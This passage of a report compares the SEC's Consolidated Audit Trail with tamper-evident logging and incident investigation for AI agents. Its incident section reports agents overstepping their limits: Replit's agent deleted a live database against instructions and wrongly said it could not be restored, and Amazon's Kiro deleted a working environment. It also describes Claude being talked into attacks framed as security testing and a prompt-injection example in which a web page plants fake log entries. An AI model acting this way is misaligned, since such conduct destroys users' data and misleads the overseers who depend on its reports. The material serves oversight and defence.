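If an agent's identifier is only a line of text, a fraudulent agent can copy the identifier of a respectable one. Digital signatures largely solve this, because a copied identifier is useless without the private key. But a signature proves only that someone with the key sent the request. A deployer could sign for a tested model while running a different one, and anyone who steals the key can sign anything. Special hardware can verify which software it is running, at extra cost. Without it, the identifier is only as trustworthy as the deployer, which is also true of EU algorithm codes.

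Shared credentials are probably a more common problem. Giving an agent an existing password takes a minute, while setting up a delegated token takes work by both the deployer and the service. A deployer can reduce the damage by giving each agent its own account and recording which employee started each task. If a service supports only one login, an investigator can separate the agent's actions from the employee's only by using the deployer's own log.

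A central registry would only need to list deployers, which could issue identifiers for their own instances, much as brokers assign firm-designated IDs without asking the SEC. Registering every instance centrally would be impractical because a company might start ten thousand in an hour and delete them all by evening. The deployer would have to keep a record of each instance's model, prompt, tools and user after the instance was gone, because the identifier could not be traced to anything without that record.

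The hardest objection is the loss of anonymity. People have good reasons to use an agent anonymously, for instance to research an illness or contact a journalist, and a permanent identifier would let websites link everything the agent does. SIFMA, a trade group for brokers, told the SEC that its members had a similar worry about the CAT. Once a regulator knows who is behind a customer identifier, it can in theory follow that investor's trading forever. The SEC answered that the CAT's rules on security, access and logging are designed to prevent such misuse.

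Agents could have a different identifier for each website, as OpenID Connect already allows for people. Websites could not easily compare these identifiers, and an intermediary would reveal the user's name only in response to a legal request. In the stock market, that intermediary is the broker, which has to know its customers. A model company or cloud provider could be the intermediary for many agents, though it would learn a great deal about its users.

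Someone who runs a freely downloadable model at home needs no such intermediary, but a bank can still refuse payments from an agent without a verified operator. A site for blogs or open-source code would find it harder to refuse unidentified agents because they can pose as people. To exclude them reliably, the site would have to ask its human users to prove who they are too.

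## Checking that records are complete and unaltered

Linked and timestamped records are useful only if they match what happened. A broker could leave out an order, report the wrong size, or change its files before an investigator asks for them. The CAT's processor checks firms' reports for errors and gaps, and a separate SEC rule makes it hard for brokers to alter their records unnoticed.

### How the CAT tests reports

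Some mistakes, such as a future timestamp or a code that isn't on the list of allowed values, are visible in a single report. The processor finds others by comparing a firm's reports with each other. If Firm B reports routing order B-12 but never reported accepting it, Firm B gets an error notice.

A firm can pass all these tests with a consistent but false account. The main protection against that is two-sided reporting, in which the sender and the receiver of an order must both report the handoff. If Firm B leaves out the 200 shares it sent to Exchange Y, the exchange's report has no match. Price and size aren't among the fields that must match, so a wrong size doesn't break the link, but a regulator can spot it by comparing the two reports.

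The CAT NMS Plan's *Weekly Industry Checkpoint Call* (2020) gives results for stocks from October 5 to 9, 2020, shortly before matching errors began to count against firms:

| Problem | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Late | 0.48% |
| Rejected | 0.02% |
| Inconsistent with the firm's other reports | 0.03% |
| Order sent to another broker, no match | 8.5% |
| Order received from another broker, no match | 10.4% |
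| Order sent to an exchange, no match | 27.5% |
| Off-exchange trade, no match in the public trade reports | 33.5% |

The last four percentages cover only reports that should have had a match. When the processor tested firms' reports on their own, only about 0.5% were in error, but the rate with every kind of error included was between 6.8% and 7.9%, depending on the day.

Many of the unmatched orders were probably in the database twice under different descriptions. For orders sent to exchanges, 71% of the failures were session mismatches, in which the two sides gave different names for the connection. Some firms named the wrong exchange. Others put a "B" or an "S" in front of a trade number in one report and left it out of the other. The processor also mistakenly sent error notices to small firms that didn't have to report yet.

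Matching between brokers took effect for stocks on October 26, 2020, with 1,178 firms reporting, according to A-Team Insight's *The Next CAT Deadline is Here*. The processor could tell two firms that their reports disagreed but, as A-Team Insight noted, had no way to help them settle whose mistake it was. The firms had to work that out themselves before the correction deadline.

### Error rates since the launch

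In August 2020, FINRA proposed a condition for retiring OATS, the older audit trail. According to FlexTrade's *CAT Compliance Ramps Up*, the industry's error rate had to stay at or below 5% before corrections and 2% after them for 180 days. These rates were averages across all firms, so an individual firm could have a much higher rate without delaying the retirement.

The CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026) gives April 2026 error rates of 0.2646% for stocks and 0.0700% for options. The stock rate is about a twenty-eighth of the October 2020 average, but the comparison is rough because the earlier figure was a trial calculation and the reporting rules have changed since. At the 2020 volume of about 12.5 billion stock reports a day, the April 2026 rate would still mean about 33 million errors a day.

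The error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of records processed, so it leaves out events that nobody reports. Suppose a customer places an order with Firm A and cancels it before Firm A sends it anywhere. No other firm has a record of the order, so if Firm A doesn't report it, the processor has nothing to compare. A regulator would have to examine Firm A's own books to find the omission.

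Firms get monthly report cards that compare them with similar firms, but the public sees only the industry's rates. The separate report cards for customer and account data ended after the March 2026 edition, following the SEC's approval of a cost-cutting amendment. The rates can also be slightly wrong. The CAT NMS Plan's *Report Card* (2025) lists a fault that marked some on-time reports as late on days when the market closed early. The fault dated from November 2020 and was still unresolved in April 2025.

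In April 2026 the SEC asked whether the CAT should have to meet a specified error rate, and whether the rate should depend on the type of data. The rate probably should vary by type, because a wrong customer code can send an investigator after the wrong person, while a misspelled session name usually wastes some of a firm's time.

### The case for reporting each order once

Trading firms argue that much two-sided reporting is duplication. The FIA Principal Traders Group, a trade association, asked the SEC in June 2025 to stop requiring brokers to report orders and cancellations that they send to exchanges. Citadel Securities, a large market maker, wants the CAT to use the exchanges' data where possible.

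They have a reasonable case. An exchange already records every order it receives, and its clock is far more accurate than a broker's has to be. The second report costs money to prepare, match, repair and store, and with error rates now so low, it may seem to add little. But firms may have become accurate partly because the processor kept sending them error notices. The error rates from October 2020 suggest how accurate firms' reports were before those reports had to match.

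The larger loss would be the link to the customer. Exchange Y can report that order R-802 came from Firm B, but only Firm B's report shows that R-802 was part of B-12, which came from Firm A's customer. Without that report, the trail from the exchange stops at Firm B, unless brokers send their internal order numbers to the exchange with every order. Regulators would also lose the time Firm B sent the order, which helps them check how long it took to arrive. If Firm B claimed to have sent an order that Exchange Y never received, the CAT would have no record of the dispute.

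The SEC has already accepted reports from only one side for port-level settings, and it has asked whether the need for a second report should vary by product. That need could also vary by destination. Two reports are most valuable when an order passes between two brokers, because neither has an exchange's clock. For orders sent to exchanges, brokers could report only the link between the two order numbers and a daily count of orders sent. The count would reveal a missing order with little reporting, but it wouldn't reveal a wrong price.

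Better data formats might remove part of the problem. The Financial Information Forum (FIF) and SIFMA, the brokers' trade group, told the SEC in 2023 that two-sided reporting might have worked better with a common format based on FIX, the standard language for order messages. Firms would have taken their reports directly from the systems that send those messages, instead of from downstream "ticket" systems. This fits the 2020 results, since a firm is more likely to garble a connection name when copying it between systems.

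The SEC's November 2026 proposal seems to leave two-sided reporting in place for now. According to Legis1, exchanges and brokers would report independently of each other.

### Storage under Rule 17a-4

An investigator who doubts a CAT report can ask for the broker's own records. SEC Rule 17a-4 specifies how long brokers must keep them, typically three or six years, and in what form.

In 1997 the SEC allowed brokers to store the records electronically if nobody could overwrite or erase them before the required period ended. The industry calls this WORM storage, for "write once, read many". Early systems used optical discs that a computer could write to only once. Later ones use software that prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. If an employee finds a wrong price on an order ticket, the firm has to add a corrected ticket and keep the original.

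FINRA has punished firms just for storing records where they could be altered. In December 2016 it fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for keeping large numbers of electronic records outside write-once, read-many (WORM) storage.

In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative. A broker may now use a system that allows changes, provided the system keeps a complete history of them. The history must show every modification and deletion, when it was made and, where applicable, who made it. The firm must also be able to recreate the original record from this history. If someone changes a price from $20 to $21, an examiner can still find the $20, the time of the change and the employee's name. Firms had complained that WORM required them to keep a second copy of their records that they never used in their business.

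Write-once, read-many (WORM) storage prevents changes to records. The alternative is more practical, but it allows changes and relies on the software to keep a visible history of every one. An administrator who can switch off that history can alter a record without leaving a trace, so a firm has to restrict that power and keep a record of who has it.

Either method would work for an agent's action log, although this is an inference from the broker rule. A log entry describes something that has already happened, so a deployer rarely has a good reason to edit one. WORM storage would therefore be less inconvenient for agent logs than for business records that staff update every day.

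### How a hash chain works

Researchers who want to make agent logs tamper-evident usually start with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digest of the entry before it. A digest is the output of a hash function, the same kind of function that the CAT uses to disguise social security numbers.

Here are three entries from the email case. The digests are invented and shortened to four characters (a real SHA-256 digest has 64).

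| Entry | Content | Digest of the previous entry | Digest of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy check blocks the first draft | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Employee approves the second draft | 7c1e | a940 |
| 3 | Email tool sends the second draft | a940 | 35d8 |

Suppose someone at the company later changes "blocks" to "allows" in entry 1. The digest of entry 1 becomes e2b6, but entry 2 still contains the old digest, 7c1e, so anyone who recalculates the digests will see the mismatch. The person who made the edit can replace 7c1e with e2b6 in entry 2, but that changes the digest of entry 2, which no longer matches the a940 in entry 3. To hide the edit, they have to rewrite every later entry.

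He can easily do that if he controls the log. A computer can rebuild a chain of several thousand entries in less than a second, and the new chain will be consistent. But it will end in a different digest, so anyone outside the company who has a copy of the original one, 35d8, can detect the fraud. Without an outside copy, a hash chain protects a log only from people who can't rewrite all of it.

An outside copy doesn't help detect events that were never logged. If the agent sends a second email through a route that the logging software doesn't cover, entry 3 is still a valid end to the chain. The chain also can't show whether an entry was true when it was recorded. If the software records an approval that nobody gave, the digests will show only that the entry hasn't changed since.

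### A flight recorder for agents

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built and tested a log of this kind. Their software intercepts each tool call and records eight things about it:

- the action the model proposed
- the result of any policy check
- any human approval
- the command that ran
- its effects
- the documents and earlier results the agent was using
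- the versions of its code
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one

The records leave out the model's reasoning text because it varies between models and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and because contracts may forbid logging it.

The recorder links the events in a hash chain and groups them into batches of, for example, 100. For each batch, it builds a Merkle tree by hashing the events' digests in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one digest remains. A company can then prove that an event belonged to a batch of 100 by revealing about seven digests instead of the whole batch. The recorder keeps the log private, but it combines each batch's final digest with that of the previous batch and publishes the result on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls.

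The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten different positions:

| Tampering | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle trees | With public digests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

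The hash chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its digest. Only comparison with the public digests detected a second version of the log, which a dishonest company could show to a different investigator. There were no false alarms. These results follow almost entirely from the mathematics, so they are better evidence that the software works than that it would withstand a determined attacker.

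The overhead is small. The researchers write that the full system adds about 48 microseconds per event, but that figure includes the 20 or so their plain log already took, so the extra time is closer to 27. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. Publishing the digests for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheap secondary network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain.

Larger batches require fewer published digests but leave recent events unprotected for longer. At one event per second, an intruder could rewrite up to 100 seconds of history before its digest is published if each batch holds 100 events, or about 17 minutes if each holds 1,000. Once an intruder controls the machine, the recorder can't guarantee that new entries are true.

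Structured fields also made the log easier to search. A text search of the plain log for one policy check returned 79 results, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured log returned only that one. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the searches themselves, so the advantage may be smaller in a real investigation.

Most deployers probably don't need the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain with WORM storage is enough for internal audits, and that companies that have already agreed on an auditor may find a trusted timestamping service cheaper and simpler. They consider public digests useful mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed beforehand on anyone to trust. They did not test their system against these alternatives.

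### How well existing agent systems protect their logs

Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained and digitally signed. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records, and one of those covers the training and deployment of models, not the tool calls of a running agent. They surveyed mostly research projects, including safety benchmarks not designed as audit systems, so their results provide little evidence about how many companies protect their logs.

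The other evidence on current practice is also indirect. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. These weaknesses could let an attacker corrupt a log or misuse a tool, but the scan didn't measure how often log entries were missing or false.

There is stronger evidence that better logging is practical. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and stores a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. Aegis took a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, including the policy check, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

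They also show that a log can have no missing entries and still lack the information an auditor needs. Suppose a company requires human approval for any email that contains customer data. If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't determine whether an email broke the rule. Even with such a field, a blank may mean that nobody approved the email or that the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit entries for the start and end of each phase, which would make it easy to spot an approval phase that starts but never ends.

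If the log is missing, investigators may still be able to infer from the agents' text which agent wrote which part. One method that Nian and colleagues describe hides a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words. It attributed 82% to 87% of the word fragments in a joint text to the right agent. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, the figure fell to between 21% and 25%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The method can't show whether anyone approved an email, and it can't restore an altered log.

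### Independent records kept by tools

The best check on an agent's log may be a record that the deployer doesn't control. When an agent calls an outside tool, the tool's provider usually has its own log of the request. The two logs can serve the same purpose as the reports from Firm B and Exchange Y, because a missing or false entry in one conflicts with the entry in the other. This comparison with two-sided reporting is an inference.

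In the email case, the deployer's log would have outside support for some events and not for others:

| Event | Who else may have a record |
|---|---|
| Agent queries an outside service | The service |
| Model writes two drafts | The model's developer, if it keeps the text |
| Policy check blocks the first draft | Nobody |
| Employee approves the second draft | Nobody, unless another company runs the approval system |
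| Email goes out | The email provider and the recipient |

The blocked draft is like an order that a customer cancels before her broker sends it anywhere. A deployer that wants others to believe its account of such events needs another safeguard, such as giving an outsider a digest of the log every few minutes. The deployer should also run the logging software where the agent can't change it, since an agent with write access to its own log could alter or disable the log.

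Companies can compare their logs before any incident occurs. If the deployer's log shows 412 emails on a given day and the provider's shows 415, three emails left by a route that the deployer isn't recording. The deployer can close such routes by storing the passwords for its tools only in the software that writes the log, so that the agent can't reach a tool any other way.

The CAT's first results suggest that early comparisons will produce many false alarms. Two companies may record the same call under different names or count a retry differently, which is another reason for both to store a shared handoff number.

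When one company's agent delegates to another's, the logs can also protect each other. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the second agent's log includes the digest of the entry in which the first agent delegated the task. In the parcel case, the logistics company would therefore hold a digest from the retailer's log. If the retailer later rewrote that entry or anything before it, the digest would no longer match. This protection would not require a blockchain, as long as the logistics company kept its copy.

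These checks don't work if the same people control both records. A company that runs its own email server can edit the server's log as easily as the agent's. If an outside provider runs the server, the deployer usually has to negotiate access to the logs in its contract, and a small customer may have to accept whatever the provider offers.

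## Reconstructing an incident from the records

An investigator with complete and unaltered records can usually establish what happened, but not always why. The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 is the best-studied example in US markets. Regulators needed months to assemble the data, and researchers who had the data were still arguing about the cause years later.

### The crash

At about 2:40 p.m. on May 6, 2010, US stock indexes fell about 5% in five minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost roughly 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained almost all of them in the next fifteen.

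The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 stock index. The contracts were worth about $50,000 each and traded only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The timeline below combines the official report with *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a 2010 speech by the SEC adviser Gregg Berman. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length.

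| Eastern Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Morning | Buyers' waiting orders for the E-mini total about 100,000 contracts |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts an automated program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:40 | Buyers' waiting orders are down to about 15,000 contracts |
| 2:45:28 | Only about 1,000 are left, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
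| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | Most prices are back near their earlier levels |

Some stocks that had cost $30 or more traded for a penny. Others briefly sold for more than $100,000 a share, according to Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation.

### Weeks for futures, months for stocks

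The SEC investigated the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the E-mini. On May 18, twelve days after the crash, their staffs published a preliminary report that contained facts but did not explain the crash. The final report came out on September 30.

The CFTC needed only a few weeks to collect its data because the E-mini traded on a single exchange. By early July it had analyzed the full order book (the list of all waiting buy and sell orders) and found that buyers had been disappearing for most of the day.

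The SEC wanted to know whether the same thing had happened in stocks, and whether it had happened earlier. It needed order books for thousands of stocks from many exchanges, each with its own formats. Some exchanges could supply them. For the others, staff tried to rebuild the books from OATS and the exchanges' own audit trails. According to the SEC's 2012 release in the Federal Register, this failed mainly because staff could not put events from different sources in the right sequence and could not find and remove duplicate orders. For example, if Firm A, Firm B and Exchange X each list the same order for 100 shares under unrelated numbers, there seem to be orders for 300 shares.

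Staff combined order books from four exchanges, which held more than 5.3 billion records and covered an estimated 90% of the day's orders and trades. According to Berman, a dedicated team worked on this for three months and had everything in one database by mid-August. The SEC later said the work took nearly five months, which probably includes the analysis.

The combined data showed that buyers disappeared from the futures market first and from the stock market afterwards. Staff mostly worked with totals for each minute, which was precise enough to establish this order. Market experts had warned them that they could not reconstruct trading to the millisecond.

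Berman said that with a consolidated audit trail he could have given his speech "a few months ago". That may be optimistic, because the SEC was also interviewing market participants until mid-August. A better database might have helped staff choose whom to interview first, but they would still have needed the interviews. The CAT leaves out futures, so investigators of a similar crash today would still have to combine its data with the CFTC's.

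### What the interviews added

More than 20 SEC staff questioned trading firms, brokers, fund managers and exchanges, holding up to four interviews a day. The staff expected to hear about technical problems, such as the New York Stock Exchange's automatic slowdowns or other exchanges' refusal to send orders to one of the NYSE's sister markets.

Firms said they had stopped trading because prices were moving so fast that they no longer trusted their own data, or because they had reached their internal risk limits. Procter & Gamble shares were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later. Berman found it significant that nobody was confident enough to buy at the first price, even though the shares rose more than 25% in the next five minutes.

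No audit trail has a field for "we thought our price feed was broken", so regulators had to ask.

### Disputes about the cause

The official report emphasized the mutual fund company's selling program, which was designed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. Its selling could become self-reinforcing. If traders traded 30,000 contracts in one minute, the program's target for the next would be 2,700. If high-frequency traders then doubled the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, its target would rise to 5,400, even though no new long-term buyers had arrived.

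Several researchers and market participants disputed parts of this account:

- **The size of the sale.** CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* calls the order "large but basically unremarkable". According to the official report, however, it led to the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year.
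- **High-frequency traders.** Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days, while the slower market makers changed their behavior. All these intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale.
- **The link between markets.** Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, suggest that traders stopped buying in one market and selling in the other, which normally keeps futures and stock prices together. The seller then had to rely on the buyers in a single market.

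Better data settled one dispute. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the mutual fund company had never submitted orders that would trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen examined the mutual fund company's trading and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

The remaining disputes are harder to settle because they concern what would have happened otherwise. Researchers disagree about whether prices would have crashed if the company had sold more slowly, or if high-frequency traders had stayed out. They can't rerun May 6, so they have to use models, and they choose different ones.

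Missing data may still have played a part. According to WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* (2016), Aldrich and colleagues said the cause was hard to determine because nobody could fully reconstruct the market's events. But the disagreement extends to the E-mini, which had the best records. Kirilenko and colleagues had every E-mini trade, with codes for the buyer's and seller's accounts. The timestamps were only to the second, but a sequence number gave the order of trades within each second.

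### The trader charged five years later

In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home near London, with manipulating their price. According to the CFTC's complaint (2015), he used a program that typically placed four to six very large sell orders at neighboring prices. The program kept moving the orders so they stayed near the market price but rarely traded.

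Hedgeweek, citing a later court order, reports that Sarao's program ran for more than four hours on the day of the crash and changed its orders over 81,000 times, but sold only 81 contracts. At times, these orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book. Sarao canceled them at 2:40 p.m., around the time the steepest fall began.

Navinder Singh Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. He also agreed to pay more than $38 million and admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

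Fortune (2016) describes the study by Aldrich and colleagues as the first to examine the day's trading by the millisecond. They thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders had caused the crash, and blamed market conditions and the large sale, much as the official report had. This conflicts less with the prosecution's case than it seems to, because the criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, alleged only that Sarao had contributed to the imbalance, which was one of several causes.

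The five-year delay is more troubling, and missing data doesn't explain it, since the CFTC had the full order book within weeks. But its investigators were trying to explain a crash, not looking for a spoofer, and someone who sold 81 contracts would barely show up in a study of completed trades. The law firm Hagens Berman says a whistleblower it represented prompted the cases. The firm has an interest in advertising this, but it plausibly explains why investigators returned to old data with a new question.

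Stock market investigators might now find that such data no longer exists. Better Markets says the SEC has allowed the CAT to delete data more than three years old, although the time limit for securities fraud cases is generally five years. If the same rule had applied to the E-mini, the central records of May 2010 would have been gone by May 2013. Brokers would still have had some records, but investigators would have had to collect and link them again.

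### What regulators have used the CAT for

The first major market study to use CAT data was about GameStop, a video game retailer whose shares rose from about $17 at the start of January 2021 to almost $350 on January 27. Many commentators thought a short squeeze caused the rise. In a short squeeze, investors who have bet against a stock must buy it to limit their losses, which pushes the price up further.

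SEC staff published their study in October 2021. The number of accounts trading GameStop each day had risen from fewer than 10,000 to almost 900,000. Short sellers had bought shares to close their positions, but these purchases were a small part of all buying, and the price stayed high afterwards. Staff concluded that enthusiasm among other buyers had kept the price up. They could not determine whether those buyers believed in the company or wanted to hurt the short sellers.

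Account-level data let the study separate the short sellers' purchases from everyone else's, which prices and volumes alone could not have done. Even with this data, the study took almost nine months, longer than the Flash Crash report took.

Better Markets cites three enforcement cases in which the SEC said its staff had used the CAT:

| Charged | Alleged scheme | Alleged profit | What the CAT probably added |
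|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | An employee of an asset manager told a friend about its large orders, and the friend traded first | At least $47 million | The timing of the friend's trades compared with the manager's orders |
| December 2024 | A trader placed and canceled false orders, sometimes through several brokers | More than $380,000 | The canceled orders, and the links between his accounts |
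| August 2025 | Two employees of a company that handled public filings traded on clients' secrets | More than $2 million | Mainly speed |

The last column is an inference from what each data source contains. The spoofing case is the strongest evidence for the CAT, because the electronic blue sheets leave out canceled orders. But the trader also used accounts in other people's names, which the customer identifier would not have connected to him. The insider trading case is the weakest, since blue sheets record completed trades and customers' names. In the parts of its announcements that the letter quotes, the SEC says only that staff used the CAT. Better Markets goes further and claims that the SEC could not have uncovered the misconduct without it.

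The time investigators save may matter more than a few prominent cases. In 2012 the SEC was receiving over 200 tips a month about market activity, and even a preliminary check could require data from several exchanges. Finding out exactly when a customer had traded took three sets of records and sometimes many months, so some investigators didn't try. FINRA and the New York Stock Exchange's owner argued at the time that manipulation often involves trading on one market to move a price on another. FINRA now depends on the CAT for surveillance across markets.

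### Doubts about its value

It is hard to say how much regulators would lose without the CAT, because a list of successful cases doesn't show how often staff use the database or how many of those cases they could have brought without it. In April 2026, almost ten years after approving the plan, the SEC was still asking the public which regulatory uses the system had to support.

At least one planned function of the CAT has proved unnecessary. The system was originally supposed to link orders to the public price quotes at the time, which Berman's team had found surprisingly difficult. The SEC notes in a footnote to its concept release that it has exempted the system from this requirement. Regulators still get the quotes and can match them to orders when needed, so demand for a permanent link was probably low.

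The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wants to abolish the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Morrison (2026) argues in *CEI Comments on the Consolidated Audit Trail*, submitted to the SEC, that any value the CAT has to law enforcement can't outweigh its constitutional problems. This argument doesn't require him to show that the CAT is useless, and he offers little evidence that it is. His main figures come from banking, where 28.7 million reports on customers in 2025 led to only 275 investigations by the tax authority's criminal division. These figures leave out investigations by other agencies, and they concern reports about individual bank customers, whereas the CAT is a database that investigators search when they already have a suspicion.

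Trading firms' letters mostly ask the SEC to remove duplicate or rarely used data, not to stop tracking orders. The SEC could help settle the argument over what to remove by publishing figures on how often staff use each type of data, which would not reveal any investigation.

### Three agent incidents

Investigators of agent incidents face the same two problems, missing records and disputed causes. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 illustrate them.

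In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an application. Lemkin had told it not to make any changes. The chat record, which he published in part, left little doubt about the agent's instructions or actions. When he asked why it had deleted the database, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he did.

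The SEC could interview traders about May 6 because they remembered it. An agent's later explanation is new text that the model produces from the conversation, and it may be unrelated to what caused the original action. Investigators should treat it as a lead at best. Reasoning text that the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, though not conclusive.

In the second case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic's records showed how the hackers had divided up the attack and persuaded Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. But Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, so confirming a break-in required the targets' records as well as Anthropic's log of what Claude had reported. Anthropic attributed the attack to a group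 sponsored by the Chinese state, but published little evidence that outsiders could check.

The third case resembles the argument over Sarao. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had interrupted one of the company's cloud services for 13 hours the previous December after deciding to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an employee's access rights had been broader than intended and that any other tool could have caused the same problem.

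Both accounts could be true. The interruption would not have happened if the agent had chosen a smaller repair, or if its permissions had been narrower. Investigators can establish both facts from a log of actions and permissions, but they can't tell from it which one to call the cause. This may not matter much for prevention, since Amazon could fix both, but it matters more when a court has to decide who pays.

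### When the developer has no records

Sometimes the developer of a model can't say whether it was involved in an incident. In 2026, a strike during the US-Israeli war on Iran killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military's targeting system, Maven, reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026).

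Records may still exist despite his answer. The military used the system, and another company, Palantir, supplied the software around the model. Either may have logs that Anthropic can't see, much as Exchange X can't see who placed the order it received. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

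Investigators could test part of this with a good log. If it included the documents the system retrieved, with their dates, they could see whether the information about the school was out of date. If it also included Claude's output, they could see whether the model had recommended the target or only summarized a file. To find out how much weight an officer gave that output, they would have to ask the officer.

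### Can anyone find the faulty step?

Even when investigators have a complete trace, it can be too long for a person to read. Researchers have tested whether AI models can find the cause of a failure from such a trace.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a test built from the failures of 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, people marked the agent responsible and the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. The best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time, but the step containing the decisive error only 14.2% of the time.

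TRAIL, a 2025 test from Patronus AI, used 148 OpenTelemetry traces in which people had marked 841 errors. Models had to find each error and name its type. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

Newer methods soon raised these numbers. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) had a model suggest a hidden cause, propose a correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. On Who&When, it found the right step in 47.5% of failures in automatically designed systems, up from 16.7% with the earlier method. For hand-designed systems, whose logs are longer and more complex, the figure rose from 12.1% to 29.3%.

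*AgentRx* (2026), from Microsoft researchers, uses 115 failed runs, including customer service tasks and cloud service repairs. Its software derives rules from the tools' specifications and the company's policies, checks every step against them, and gives a model the list of violations. With this method, the model found the critical step 23.6 percentage points more often than a model that was simply asked to find it. The method resembles the CAT processor's checks and works only if the log includes the policies that applied.

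Models have improved greatly since these tests, so current ones would probably score higher. But the early results are a useful warning because the models usually chose the wrong step even with the entire trace. The tasks also had known correct answers, whereas people may disagree about what the agent should have done in a real incident.

Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, warn that content from an attacker can distort an agent's logs. For example, a web page could include a fake log entry saying that a manager approved a payment. The page could also include instructions to any AI model that later reads the log. Logging software should therefore store outside text in a separate, clearly marked field.

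### Running the task again

If a deployer has kept the right information, it can restore an agent to an earlier point, change one thing and run the task again. This gives people investigating an agent incident a major advantage over financial regulators, who can't rerun the May 6 flash crash without the mutual fund company's sell order.

*AgenTracer* (2025) used this method to produce training data. Its software replaced individual steps in failed runs with corrected ones and checked whether the task then succeeded. This tests directly whether a step was decisive, whereas the people who labeled Who&When had to judge that from the log.

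In the case of the misdirected email, the policy check's message to the agent may not have explained why the first draft was blocked. An investigator could rerun the task from that point 100 times with the original message and 100 times with a message that explained the problem. If the agent disclosed customer data in 60 of the first 100 runs and 5 of the second, the vague message was an important cause. A single rerun would prove little, because the same model can respond differently each time.

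Rerunning the agent requires the exact model, system prompt, tools and memory, plus copies of the data as it was at the time. The investigator also needs a simulated email provider, so that the test doesn't send 65 more harmful emails. Reruns are less useful for rare failures. If an agent makes a particular mistake once in 10,000 tasks, 100 reruns will almost certainly miss it. Developers also withdraw old models, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

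### What investigators should receive

The most detailed proposal is *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan. They divide the possible causes of an incident into three groups and work out what information an investigator would need to examine each. Applied to the email case, their approach might look like this:

| Possible cause | In the email case | Information needed |
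|---|---|---|
| The system's design | The system prompt valued speed over caution | System prompt, model version, documentation and access to the model |
| The circumstances | The database returned more customer data than the task required | Tool descriptions, permissions and the data returned |
| An error by the agent | It misread the refusal as an objection to the wording | Full activity log, including reasoning text |

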